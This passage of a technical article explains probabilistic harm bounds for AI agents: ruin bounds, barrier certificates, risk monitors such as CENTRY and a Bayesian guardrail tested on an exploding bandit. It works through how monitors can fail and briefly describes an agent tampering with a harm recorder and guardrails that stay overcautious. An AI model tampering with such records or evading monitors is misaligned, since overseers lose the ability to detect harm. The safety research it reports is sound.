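This is Lundberg's inequality. Actuaries call the largest suitable $\theta$ the adjustment coefficient. *Approximations to ultimate ruin probabilities with a Wienner process perturbation* (2021) gives the corresponding bound for an insurer whose surplus also fluctuates continuously. A suitable $\theta$ exists if the drift is negative and large upward jumps are rare enough. The expected value of $e^{\theta Y}$ is 1 at $\theta = 0$ and falls at first as $\theta$ increases, because its slope at 0 is the drift, which is negative. If upward changes are possible, it later rises, and the adjustment coefficient is the value of $\theta$ at which it returns to 1.

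#### A worked example

Suppose every step takes 0.02 off a score, and each harm adds 1. The chance of a harm is at most 0.01 after every history, so the drift is at most −0.01. The condition on $\theta$ is

$$e^{-0.02\theta}\left(1 + 0.01(e^\theta - 1)\right) \le 1 .$$

The left-hand side is 0.9961 at $\theta = 0.69$, 0.9970 at $\theta = 1$ and 1.0042 at $\theta = 1.5$. It equals 1 at $\theta \approx 1.28$. The chance that the score ever reaches 10 is therefore at most $e^{-12.8}$, or about 3 in a million. Raising the threshold by 1.8 makes the bound ten times smaller.

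If harms are independent and have a chance of exactly 0.01, the true chance of ever crossing is about 1.9 in a million. The exponential process is then a martingale that eventually tends to 0, so by the exact identity all the slack in the bound comes from overshoot. Each harm raises the score by 0.98 at once, so a crossing usually takes the score past 10 rather than exactly to it.

The score after $t$ steps is the number of harms minus $0.02t$, so the result bounds the chance that the number of harms ever reaches $10 + 0.02t$, not the chance that it ever reaches ten. After 10,000 steps that threshold is 210 harms, when about 100 would be normal. The bound is useful if subtracting 0.02 per step represents something real, such as a colleague restoring one deleted message every 50 steps.

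The bound is also sensitive to the cap. If the chance of harm is actually 0.015, $\theta$ falls to 0.56 and the bound rises to 0.37%, about 1,300 times higher. At 0.02 the drift is zero, and if the steps are independent, the score is certain to reach 10 eventually.

#### Drift that is negative only on average

The condition on $\theta$ has to hold after every history. Suppose a score rises by 1 on each of its first ten steps and falls by 1 on every later step. The score is certain to reach 10, even though its long-run average drift is negative. *Exponential bounds for the tail probability of the supremum* (2018) shows that when drift is negative only on average, a bound of the form $e^{-\theta u}$ is impossible in general without a constant in front, which may be large.

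Steps may still differ. *Lundberg-type inequalities for non-homogeneous risk models* (Zhou, Sakhanenko and Guo, 2020) uses the martingale method to bound the chance of ruin when claims and premiums change over time, and finds adjustment coefficients for models that repeat in a cycle. In some of these models, the chance of ruin falls faster as the reserve grows than it can when every step is alike.

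### A score with a floor at zero

If the score can fall below zero, a long harmless period allows more harm later. After 1,000 harmless steps, the score in the example is −20, and it would take 31 harms in quick succession to reach 10. An operator can prevent this by stopping the score from falling below zero. A backlog can't fall below zero, because a colleague can't restore messages that the agent hasn't deleted.

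With the floor, the score is certain to reach 10 eventually if harms are independent and each step has a chance of harm of exactly 0.01. Each harm adds 0.98, so eleven in a row take the score past 10 from any starting point. The chance that any given eleven steps are all harms is $10^{-22}$, but an endless run contains infinitely many separate groups of eleven steps, so one of these groups is certain to be all harms. Without the floor, this argument fails because the score drifts further and further below zero, and eleven harms are no longer enough.

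The ruin bound doesn't hold when the score is at its floor of 0. There the score can rise but can't fall, so its drift is positive. The expected next value of $e^{\theta S}$ is then about 1.025, higher than its present value of 1, which violates the supermartingale condition.

The remaining step is to bound each *excursion*, the stretch from when the score leaves zero until it returns. An excursion begins at 0.98 and must climb another 9.02 to reach the threshold. The floor has no effect while the score is above zero, so the ruin bound applies, and the chance that the excursion reaches 10 is at most $e^{-1.28 \times 9.02}$, about 10 in a million.

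An excursion starts with probability at most 0.01 at any step, so each step adds at most about one in ten million to the chance of a crossing. These chances add up as in the conditional union bound. The bound on the chance of a crossing is 0.05% for a month of 5,000 steps and 0.6% for a year of 60,000 steps. For ten million steps it is 99%, which is almost no limit, so the operator has to state the failure allowance per period.

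*On the adjustment coefficient, drawdowns and Lundberg-type bounds for random walk* (Meilijson, 2008) gives a lower limit on the average time to a crossing. It shows that a random walk that tends to rise reaches an average peak of at least $(e^{\theta d} - 1)/\theta$ before it first drops by $d$ from its peak. Reversing the sign of the unfloored score gives such a walk, and the floored score is how far that walk has dropped from its peak. The formula therefore applies with $d = 10$, and the average peak is at least 277,000. The reversed walk climbs 0.01 per step on average, so the floored score takes at least 27.7 million steps on average to reach 10. One agent taking 5,000 actions a month would need more than 450 years for that many steps, but a fleet of 1,000 would need less than six months.

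### Recent corrections for discounted data

Some monitors *discount* the past instead of having a floor. They multiply every old observation by a factor such as 0.99 at each step, so that recent behaviour counts most. Learning algorithms do the same when the environment may change, and many rely on a bound that Russac, Vernade and Cappé published in 2019. That bound was supposed to hold over the whole path, with a boundary that stops growing.

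Wu shows that this claim is false with a counterexample in which the discounted sum of independent Gaussian noise crosses a fixed boundary with probability one. The reason is similar to that for the floored score. Old noise fades, but new noise arrives at every step with the same strength. The sum could stay inside the boundary forever only if infinitely many independent noise terms all stayed below a fixed size, which has probability zero.

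The error in the 2019 proof is in the mixture. A valid mixture keeps the same weights over $\lambda$ throughout the run, but the proof uses a normal distribution whose width changes at each step, because discounting changes the weight of all the old data whenever a new observation arrives. The average at any one step still has an expected value of at most 1, so Markov's inequality gives a valid endpoint bound. But the averages at successive steps don't form a single supermartingale, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply. The proof also stops at the first crossing and draws a random $\lambda$ for each step in advance, but this doesn't fix the problem, because $\lambda$ still differs from step to step and the supermartingale property holds only for a fixed $\lambda$.

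The whole-path bound is still valid for weighted data if each observation gets its weight before its noise is known and keeps that weight afterwards.

The simplest fix is to divide the allowance $\delta$ over time. For a run of known length $T$, each step gets $\delta/T$. For an endless run, Wu gives step $t$ a share of $\delta/(2t(1+\ln t)^2)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, $\delta$ = 5% and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the claimed boundary levels off at about 3.2 in normalised units, where the process has a standard deviation of about 1. At any one late step, the chance of being outside is about 0.15%, so a check at a single time would miss the error. The corrected boundary is 6.1 for a run of a million steps. For an endless run, it is 7.1 at the millionth step and keeps rising. Wu proves that any valid boundary must reach a height of order $\sqrt{\ln(T/\delta)}$ by step $T$,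 so some growth is unavoidable.

Wu gives an incomplete list of seven later papers that use the false bound directly. In one, Wang, Liu and Zhou (2026) use the boundary to decide how to divide computing resources among learning tasks. An algorithm can still work when its proof has a gap, and often the repair changes the final guarantee only by a logarithmic factor. Wu advises checking each case, though, because the boundary may also control what the algorithm does. Other researchers had avoided the problem by claiming only an endpoint bound or by dividing the allowance over a fixed run.

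## Certifying in advance a system whose behaviour is modelled

The ruin bound works because $e^{\theta S}$ never rises in expectation. Engineers use the same argument for robots and other machines whose state is more complicated than a single score. They model how the state changes, then look for a function of the state whose expected change they can check in every state. If they find one, they can bound the chance of harm before the machine runs.

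### The procedure

Suppose we model the mailbox agent's backlog as follows. At each step the backlog rises by one with probability 0.1, falls by one with probability 0.2 (unless it is already zero), and otherwise stays the same. The operator also states where a run may start, here at zero, and which states are unsafe, here a backlog of 20 or more. A *barrier certificate* is a function $B$ of the state, together with numbers $\gamma$ and $c$, that meets four conditions:

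1. $B(x) \ge 0$ at every state.
2. $B(x) \ge 1$ at every unsafe state.
3. $B(x) \le \gamma$ at every state where a run may start.
4. $\mathbb{E}[B(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t = x] \le B(x) + c$ at every safe state.

The fourth condition refers only to the present state because the model assumes that nothing else in the history affects the next one.

Two standard bounds follow from Ville's inequality. If $c = 0$, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most $\gamma$. If $c > 0$, the chance of reaching one within $T$ steps is at most $\gamma + cT$. To prove them, we freeze the process when it first becomes unsafe and define $W_t = B(x_t) + c(T-t)$. At each step $B$ rises by at most $c$ on average while $c(T-t)$ falls by $c$, so $W$ is a nonnegative supermartingale. It starts at no more than $\gamma + cT$ and is at least 1 when the system becomes unsafe. When $c = 0$, the $c(T-t)$ term vanishes,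 so the bound doesn't depend on $T$.

With $\gamma = 0.01$, $c = 0.000001$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the bound is 0.01 + 0.01, or 2%. Half comes from the starting state and half from the allowed drift. The bound reaches 100% at 990,000 steps.

For the backlog, $B(x) = 2^{x-20}$ works.

| Backlog now | $B$ now | Expected next $B$ | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000095 | 0.00000105 | 0.000000095 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.00098 | 0 |
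| 19 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The drift is zero at every backlog from 1 to 19, because a rise doubles $B$, a fall halves it, and a fall is twice as likely as a rise. When the backlog is zero, it can only rise, so $c$ has to be about one in ten million. Over 10,000 steps the bound is 0.096%, while the true chance is just under 0.05%.

No certificate with $c = 0$ and $\gamma < 1$ exists for this backlog, because it is certain to reach 20 eventually, for the same reason that the floored score was certain to reach its threshold.

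### The finite-time relaxation

Harold Kushner studied such bounds in the 1960s as part of the theory of stochastic stability, which asks whether a randomly disturbed system stays near its target. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019) trace the later history in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*. Prajna and colleagues introduced barrier certificates for random systems and required that the certificate function never rise in expectation, which gives a guarantee that holds however long the system runs.

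Many systems can't have such a guarantee. Cosner and colleagues give the example of a machine that receives a new random push at every step, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The machine is unsafe whenever it is 1 or more from its target. Even the best controller has at least a 30% chance of failing at each step.

Jacob Steinhardt, who proposed supermartingales in the 2013 LessWrong thread, had already worked on this problem with the roboticist Russ Tedrake. They limited the guarantee to a finite run and allowed the function to rise by a constant $c$ per step. Control engineers call such a process a *c-martingale*.

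Santoyo and colleagues return to a more general condition of Kushner's, in which the function also shrinks in proportion to its size:

$$\mathbb{E}[B(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t = x] \le \rho B(x) + c, \qquad \rho \le 1 .$$

If $c \le 1-\rho$, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within $T$ steps is at most

$$1 - (1-\gamma)(1-c)^T .$$

This follows from tracking $1 - B$, which is at most 1 and, on average, keeps at least a fraction $1-c$ of its value at each safe step. With the earlier numbers, the bound is 1.985% instead of 2%. The gain is larger on long runs. At a million steps, $\gamma + cT$ exceeds 100%, while the product bound is 64%.

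Their proof also freezes the process if the state leaves the region that the model describes, so the bound doesn't cover any harm that happens afterwards. The operator can avoid this gap by treating the edge of the region as unsafe, but then the bound also counts harmless departures and will usually be higher.

### Finding the function

A good guess was enough to find a certificate for the backlog, but most systems need a computer search. Santoyo and colleagues search for a polynomial $B$ and rely on the fact that a sum of squares can't be negative. For example, $x^2 - 2x + 2$ equals $(x-1)^2 + 1$, so it is positive everywhere. They rewrite each condition on the certificate as a requirement that some polynomial be a sum of squares, and standard software can solve the resulting problem efficiently.

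The noise is easy to handle in this method because the expected value of a polynomial depends on the noise only through the averages of its powers. If the noise is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, its square averages $\sigma^2$ and its fourth power averages $3\sigma^4$. The software can therefore calculate the drift exactly from the model.

The search is harder when the shrinkage factor is also unknown, so Santoyo and colleagues try a range of values for it. For each value, the software minimises $\gamma + c$, a heuristic they describe as reliable in practice. Higher-degree polynomials tend to give tighter bounds but take longer to compute. The method can also search for a controller that keeps the chance of failure below a chosen level.

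The main alternative is to divide the state space into cells and analyse the resulting finite model. Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2021) point out in *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 cells per dimension, a two-dimensional system needs 10,000 cells and a six-dimensional one needs a trillion. Barrier certificates avoid the grid, but they are only a sufficient condition for safety, so a system may still be safe if the search finds no certificate. A different kind of function might have worked.

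### When Freedman's inequality gives a better bound

Cosner and colleagues use a safety margin $h$, such as a robot's distance from an obstacle, which is at least zero while the robot is safe. Ville's inequality requires a non-negative quantity, so they apply it to $M - h$, where $M$ is an upper limit on the margin. If the expected margin never falls, the chance of a failure is at most $1 - h_0/M$, where $h_0$ is the starting margin.

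Freedman's inequality needs a cap $d$ on how far the margin can land below its expected value in one step and a cap $\sigma$ on its standard deviation at each step, but it doesn't need $M$. Because $d$ and $\sigma$ are only upper limits, the bound stays valid if the noise changes shape within them.

In the earlier example, the starting margin is 5, the maximum is 10 and $d = 1$. If $\sigma = 0.1$, the two bounds change with the length of the run as follows.

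| Steps | Freedman | Ville |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3% | 50% |
| 500 | 14% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 34% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 50% |

Ville's bound depends only on the starting margin and the sign of the drift, so it doesn't get worse with time. Freedman's bound gets worse as variance accumulates, and here it passes 50% after about 1,640 steps. Both bounds are valid, so the operator may use the smaller one.

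Cosner and colleagues prove that Freedman's bound is at least as tight if the total variance, $\sigma^2$ times the number of steps, is at most $h_0 d$ and the starting margin is at least about $2.6d$ below the maximum. In the example, this proves that Freedman's bound is better for up to 500 steps, but it actually remains better for more than three times as long. Cosner and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are cautious.

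For the simulated walking robot, the margin is the distance to an obstacle, which has no maximum, so the Ville-based theorem doesn't apply. Capping the distance at 10 wouldn't fully solve this, because a margin at the cap can fall but not rise. Its drift there is negative, and the operator has to allow for that with a positive $c$.

The robot's controller considers only actions whose expected next margin is high enough, and takes the one closest to the action its walking program proposed. This is a working version of the 2013 proposal to permit only actions that don't raise a risk function in expectation. The controller's usual rule lets the expected margin shrink by a fixed proportion at each step. If it shrinks by 1% per step, only 1.8% of the starting margin is left after 400 steps to use in either bound.

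They also compare the method with a worst-case guarantee. In one simulation, the margin shrinks by 1% per step and receives a random push of at most 1. The worst-case method proves only that the margin never goes below −100, and getting near that level would take an extremely long series of the worst possible pushes. If the pushes are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the margin's standard deviation settles at about 4. Freedman's inequality gives small upper bounds on the probability that the margin falls even to levels far above −100. The failure rates in 1,000 simulated runs stayed below these bounds, often far below.

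### Certificates that a neural network represents

Polynomials are a poor fit for some systems, particularly those whose controller is itself a neural network. Researchers can then train a second network to serve as the certificate. Training usually goes as follows:

1. Sample many states and use the model to estimate the drift of the network's output at each.
2. Adjust the network to reduce a penalty, which is positive wherever one of the four conditions fails.
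3. Run a separate checker that tries to prove the conditions for every state.
4. If the checker finds states where a condition fails, add them to the sample and train again.

The guarantee comes only from the third step. A network that meets the drift condition at a million sampled states may still violate it at other states between them, where the system might spend most of its time.

A common checker evaluates the drift at grid points and uses a limit on how fast the drift can change between states. Suppose the drift changes by at most 2 per unit of distance and every state is within 0.005 of a grid point. The drift at any state is then at most 0.01 higher than at the nearest grid point, so if the drift is −0.01 or lower at every grid point, it is never positive.

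This brings back the computation that barrier certificates were supposed to avoid. The state of Cosner and colleagues' walking robot has six dimensions, so a grid with 100 points in each has a trillion points. A checker that handled a million points per second would need about 12 days for this grid and about 30 billion years for one with 12 dimensions. Better checkers divide only the regions where a coarse check fails, but they still slow down as the number of dimensions grows.

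Zhi and colleagues train networks in a similar way for their *reward martingales*, which bound a controller's total reward instead of its chance of failure. The network represents a function $V$ whose expected value after each step, plus the reward for that step, is at most its value before the step. Summing over a run shows that the expected total reward is at most $V$'s starting value minus its expected final value. If $V$ starts at 100 and is never negative, the expected total reward is at most 100. A second function with the inequality reversed gives a lower bound.

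### Risk ratings with a drift condition: CENTRY

All of these certificates need a model of the system. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a monitor meant to work without a model of the AI system itself. The monitor sees only the system's inputs and actions, and learns its own model of how hidden risks change. It rates the risk from each of three sources (the training data, the hardware, and the model or algorithm) on a scale from 0 to 1. When a rating exceeds its threshold, the monitor changes how the system uses that source, for example by disabling an unreliable database.

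#### The failure allowance

For a run of fixed length, Banerjee and Raju use the union bound. With three sources and $T$ steps there are $3T$ possible violations, and the simplest rule gives each an allowance of $\delta/3T$. The monitor must choose interventions that keep its estimate of each violation probability, plus a margin for estimation error, within this allowance.

With $\delta$ at 5% and 1,000 steps, each allowance is about 17 in a million. The error margin must be smaller than that, or no intervention can satisfy the rule. A monitor whose probabilities are wrong by 0.1 percentage points would be excellent by most standards, but its error would be about 60 times the allowance.

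#### The long-run bound

For longer runs, Banerjee and Raju track $V$, the sum of the squared amounts by which the ratings exceed their thresholds. If one rating is 0.2 over and the others are within their limits, $V$ is 0.04. They assume that

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1} \mid \mathcal{F}_t] \le (1-\alpha)V_t + \varepsilon .$$

The average of $V$ then settles at or below $\varepsilon/\alpha$, so by Markov's inequality the chance that $V$ is at least $\eta$ at a late step is at most about $\varepsilon/(\alpha\eta)$. For example, if $\alpha = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\eta = 0.01$ (which corresponds to one rating being 0.1 over its threshold), the bound is 10%.

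This is an endpoint bound, so it doesn't limit the chance that the ratings are that far over their limits at some point in the run. But the assumption has the same form as Kushner's condition, so the same numbers also give a whole-path bound. Dividing $V$ by 0.01 gives a barrier certificate with $c = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.9$. If the run starts with every rating within its limit, the chance of reaching $\eta$ within 100 steps is at most $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

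Banerjee and Raju give a whole-path bound for an endless run, under the stronger assumption that $\varepsilon = 0$. The chance that $V$ reaches $\eta$ at step $n$ or later is then at most $V_1(1-\alpha)^{n-1}/\eta$, where $V_1$ is the expected starting value. If $V_1$ is 0.04 and the other numbers are as before, the bound is below 5% from step 43 onwards.

However, the condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. When every rating is within its limit, $V$ is 0, and the condition requires the expected next value of $V$ to be 0 too. Since $V$ can't be negative, the next value must be 0. Once a system that satisfies the condition is within all its limits, it can therefore never exceed one again. That may be true of a machine with a hard safety stop, but it is implausible for a learned rating that responds to whatever a user types.

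#### From ratings to harm

These long-run bounds apply to the ratings. To bound the true risk, Banerjee and Raju add the probability that it exceeds the budget while the rating is acceptable, as with the proxies earlier.

Estimating the chance that a system exceeds a risk threshold requires knowing the true risk in enough cases, but the monitor exists because nobody observes that risk directly. The result on when ratings converge to the true risks also assumes that the hidden states determine those risks and that the monitor eventually recovers the hidden states. The data, the hardware and the model may affect behaviour in the same way, in which case the monitor can't tell which one is responsible.

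Another assumption is that the interventions work. Banerjee and Raju say that whether they do depends on the deployment, and that accurate prediction doesn't establish it.

The system has not been tested. In the example, a medical assistant tells a clinician, without citing a source, that two drugs taken together need no special monitoring. The monitor had estimated a 4% chance of such a confident answer, and it rates the risk from the data at 0.977, above the threshold of 0.3. It disables the unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree, then predicts a rating of 0.02. The inputs to this calculation are illustrative, so the drop from 0.977 to 0.02 follows from the assumptions and isn't evidence that the method works.

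### What a state and a model would be for a language-model agent

The state has to include everything that affects what happens next. For a language-model agent with fixed weights, that means the text in its context window and the outside world, including files, mailboxes, websites and the people who reply to it.

The agent's own part of the model is well defined, because anyone with the weights can calculate the probability of each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the context. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500{,}000}$ possible contexts, too many to cover with a grid or polynomial. There is no comparable model of the outside world.

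A more practical option is to keep the state small and replace the model with caps. The proof of the two standard results needs only that $B$ rises by at most $c$ on average after every history. It doesn't need a complete description of the system. For the backlog, let $p$ be the chance that it rises at the next step and $q$ the chance that it falls, given everything that has happened so far. The expected next value of $2^{x-20}$ is then

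$$2^{x-20}\left(1 + p - \frac{q}{2}\right).$$

The certificate therefore holds for any agent if $p$ is at most half of $q$ whenever the backlog is above zero, and at most 0.1 when it is zero. The operator doesn't have to know why the agent deletes messages.

A mail server can enforce one of the calculation's assumptions, that each action deletes at most one message, whatever the agent tries. Suppose there were no such limit and the agent had a one-in-a-million chance at each step of deleting a whole folder. Each such deletion could take the backlog past 20 at once, so $c$ would rise by one in a million and the bound for 10,000 steps would go from 0.1% to 1.1%.

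The caps on $p$ and $q$ are harder to enforce, because software that could recognise all wrong deletions would block them all. If $p$ is 0.15 instead of 0.1 and $q$ stays at 0.2, the backlog still tends to fall, but the chance of it reaching 20 within 10,000 steps is about one in three.

The caps must also hold for the behaviour of the people around the agent. If the colleague who restores messages goes home at six, $q$ drops to zero and the condition fails every evening. With $p = 0.1$, 100 evening actions have about a 0.2% chance of raising an empty backlog to 20, which is twice the bound for the whole 10,000-step run. The operator could fix this by blocking deletions whenever nobody is available to restore messages, which is easier than predicting what the agent will do.

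## Bounding harm when the true model of the world is unknown

The certificates described so far need either a model of the system or caps that hold after every history. An operator who has neither can consider many candidate models and weight them by the evidence. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to design a guardrail, software that checks each proposed action and rejects it if the chance of harm might be too high.

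### Many theories instead of one model

One analogy for the problem is a committee whose members each have a theory of the world. The theories all fit the data equally well and one of them is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, the majority may overrule the member who is right. If it instead adopts the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, the true chance of harm can't exceed that estimate.

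A *theory* here is a complete probabilistic model that gives the chance of each possible next observation and the chance that a proposed action causes harm, both given the history. Before the run, the operator gives each theory a *prior* weight, and the weights add up to 1. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory assigned to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The updated weight is the theory's *posterior*.

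Suppose one theory has a posterior probability of 99.9% and implies a 0.1% chance of harm from an action. The only other theory has a posterior of 0.1% and implies a 60% chance. The weighted average is 0.16%, so a guardrail that rejects actions with more than a 1% chance of harm would permit this one if it used the average. If it used the worst plausible theory, it would reject the action, as long as a posterior of 0.1% counts as plausible. The guarantee therefore depends on how low a theory's posterior must be for the guardrail to ignore it.

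### Why the true theory keeps some of its weight

Assume *realizability*, meaning that the true theory is among those considered and has positive prior weight. Let $p_t$ be its posterior probability after $t$ observations, and let $W_t = 1/p_t$. Misleading evidence can make $p_t$ fall, but $W_t$ never rises in expectation.

1. Let $q(z)$ be the probability that the true theory gives to the next observation being $z$, and let $m(z)$ be the average of all the theories' probabilities, weighted by their posteriors. Bayes' rule multiplies $p_t$ by $q(z)/m(z)$, so $W_{t+1} = W_t\, m(z)/q(z)$.
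2. The true theory generates the observations, so $z$ occurs with probability $q(z)$. Summing over the observations that can occur gives
$$\mathbb{E}[W_{t+1} \mid \mathcal{F}_t] = \sum_z q(z)\, W_t\, \frac{m(z)}{q(z)} = W_t \sum_z m(z) .$$
3. The probabilities $m(z)$ add up to at most 1, so $W_t$ is a supermartingale.

For example, suppose the true theory gives a 50% chance that somebody complains about the agent today and a rival theory gives 80%. Both start with a posterior of 50%, so $W$ is 2. A complaint lowers the true theory's posterior to 38% and raises $W$ to 2.6. If nobody complains, the posterior rises to 71% and $W$ falls to 1.4. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average of $W$ is still 2.

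The ratio $W_t/W_0$ starts at 1, so by Ville's inequality it reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. In terms of the posterior, this means

$$P\big(p_t \ge \delta\, p_0 \ \text{at every step } t\big) \ge 1 - \delta .$$

The bound holds even if the observations are dependent and the agent changes its behaviour during the run. Bengio and colleagues also show that the bound can't be improved in general. In their example, the first observation has a 5% chance under the true theory but is certain under its only rival. If the true theory starts with a weight of 1%, there is a 5% chance that its weight drops to about 0.05%. No later evidence can restore it, because the two theories agree about everything after the first observation.

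### The plausible set

The guardrail needs a cut-off $\alpha$ smaller than $\delta p_0$. It ranks the theories by posterior and adds up the weights from the top down to each theory. A theory is in the *plausible set* if its own weight is at least $\alpha$ times that running total. The total never exceeds 1, so the set includes every theory whose posterior is at least $\alpha$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory is therefore in the set at every step, and

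$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{history, action, true theory}) \le \max_{i \,\in\, \text{plausible set}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{history, action, theory } i)$$

at every step and for every action.

With 1,024 equally likely theories and $\delta$ = 5%, the cut-off must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. All the theories are plausible at the start. Once the true theory holds nearly all the weight, a rival stops being plausible when it is about 20,480 times less likely than the true theory. This takes 15 observations if each is twice as likely under the true theory as under the rival, and about 1,000 if each is only 1% more likely.

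The operator has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing which theory is true, so they need a lower limit on the true theory's prior weight. Giving every theory equal weight provides one. Another common choice is to halve a theory's weight for each extra bit in the program that describes it. A true theory that takes 1,000 bits then has a prior weight of about $10^{-301}$, and $\alpha$ must be even smaller.

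Bengio and colleagues also prove two simpler bounds. One, which needs no plausible set, is the largest product of posterior and harm probability over all theories, divided by $\delta p_0$. With 1,024 theories, dividing by $\delta p_0$ makes the product 20,480 times larger, so the bound often exceeds 100%.

The other result requires distinct theories and independent observations from a fixed distribution. The true theory's posterior then tends to 1, so it eventually exceeds every other theory's. From then on, the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability assigns harm at least its true probability, because a theory with a smaller posterior can have a larger product only if its harm probability is larger. But the result doesn't give the amount of data needed, and an agent that learns as it acts doesn't produce independent observations.

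### From one decision to the whole run

Suppose the guardrail permits an action only if its chance of harm is at most $C$ under every plausible theory. This caps the risk of each decision, but the risk of the whole run still grows with the number of decisions. Over $T$ actions, the chance of any harm is at most $\delta + TC$.

1. Let $B_t$ be the event that the true theory is in the plausible set when the guardrail checks action $t$. The history before the action determines whether $B_t$ occurs.
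2. If $B_t$ occurs and the guardrail permits the action, the chance of harm is at most $C$. The probability that $B_t$ occurs and action $t$ causes harm is therefore at most $C$.
3. Adding these up, the probability of harm at any step where $B_t$ occurs is at most $TC$.
4. Any other harm requires $B_t$ to fail at some step, which has probability at most $\delta$.

The proof checks $B_t$ one step at a time because whether the true theory stays plausible for the whole run depends on later observations, including whether harm occurs. The same argument with conditional survival probabilities gives the slightly better bound $\delta + 1 - (1-C)^T$.

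| Rejection level $C$ | Actions $T$ | $\delta + TC$, with $\delta$ = 5% | Better bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | no limit | 98% |
| 1% | 25 | 30% | 27% |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 55% | 44% |
| 0.001% | 5,000 | 10% | 9.9% |

The operator counts $\delta$ only once toward the total chance of harm, because the bound on the posterior covers the whole path. To keep the total chance of harm below 1% over 5,000 actions, the operator could set $\delta$ to 0.5% and $C$ to just under one in a million. The rejection level can also vary between steps, like the allowances for irreversible harm, as long as the levels add up to a fixed total.

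The selection problem applies here as well if the agent chooses actions using information that the guardrail lacks.

### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a *bandit*, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms and receives a random reward. Their bandit has ten arms, each described by a list of ten zeros and ones that the agent can see. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both its list and a hidden list of the same length have a 1. Each reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1.

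There are 1,024 possible hidden lists and so 1,024 theories, which start with equal weight. Each reward is evidence about every arm. The agent favours arms with higher expected rewards but chooses partly at random.

The bandit explodes and ends the episode if a single payment exceeds a fixed level, set at about the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode. An arm whose average equals that level explodes half the time. Bengio and colleagues chose this design to imitate cases where what the user wants to maximise, such as profit, conflicts with safety. Episodes last at most 25 steps and also end early if the guardrail rejects every arm.

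They ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, at several rejection levels.

| Guardrail rejects an arm if its chance of exploding exceeds $C$ according to | Result |
|---|---|
| The true theory (a "cheating" guardrail, for comparison) | Almost no deaths when $C$ is small, many when $C$ is 10% |
| The average over theories, weighted by posterior | No deaths when $C$ is small, frequent deaths when it is larger, and generally less reward than the cheating guardrail |
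| The worst theory in the plausible set | Depends strongly on $\alpha$ |
| The theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability | Few deaths and little reward, although the data are not independent |

The deaths under the cheating guardrail at $C$ = 10% show how the risk of a single action differs from the risk over a whole episode. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, 93% of episodes would end in one within 25 steps.

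With $\alpha$ close to 0, the plausible-set guardrail rejected almost every arm, so there were few deaths and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and deaths were frequent. The extra risk increased the reward up to a point, but at $C$ = 10% early deaths eventually reduced it. For intermediate values of $\alpha$, the guardrail performed much like the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

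The theorem guarantees that the guardrail's estimate is at least the true chance of harm with probability $1 - 1{,}024\,\alpha$, which is negative once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.001. The guarantee therefore covers only the cautious end of this range, not the middle settings that earned reward.

Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the estimate was high enough when an agent picked arms uniformly at random. For larger $\alpha$, it was high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms that explode half the time, the estimate was usually too low when $\alpha$ was large, so the high overall rate came from the safer arms.

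### Theories that the evidence can't separate

A guardrail can also stay too cautious however much data it collects. Suppose a rival theory agrees with the true theory about everything the mailbox agent has done so far, but predicts that archiving a message will probably destroy it. The two theories give every observation the same probability, so the ratio of their weights never changes. The guardrail rejects archiving because the rival theory is plausible, so it never gets the observation that would refute that theory. Bengio and colleagues list how to limit this kind of overcaution as an open problem.

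Keeping such rivals helps when the record of harm can differ from the harm itself. Suppose one theory describes when harm occurs and another describes when the recorder reports it. They agree on all the data while the recorder works, so with a small enough $\alpha$, both are likely to stay in the plausible set until the recorder first fails. If the first theory counts tampering with the recorder as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. If the recorder does fail, the later data follow the second theory, and the first can quickly lose its weight.

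### Pessimistic agents with a mentor

Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour as one possible remedy for overcaution. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already studied an agent with such a mentor. The agent keeps a posterior over a countable set of world-models and takes the most probable ones until they cover a fraction $\beta$ of the total weight. It then follows the plan whose worst-case reward across those models is highest.

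Such an agent would avoid trying anything new, so at any step it may ask the mentor to choose the action. To decide, it samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its posteriors and estimates the reward the mentor would collect. It defers to the mentor when that estimate exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or when that worst-case reward is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of asking tends to zero. Their safety result covers the agent's whole lifetime. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened, such as sending the customer records to an outsider. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at least

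$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w} .$$

Here $w$ is the prior weight of the true world-model. The proof uses a copy of the true model in which all rewards are zero forever once $E$ has happened, and $c_E$ is the copy's prior weight divided by $w$.

1. Until $E$ happens, the copy and the true model make identical predictions, so the copy's posterior is always $c_E$ times that of the true model.
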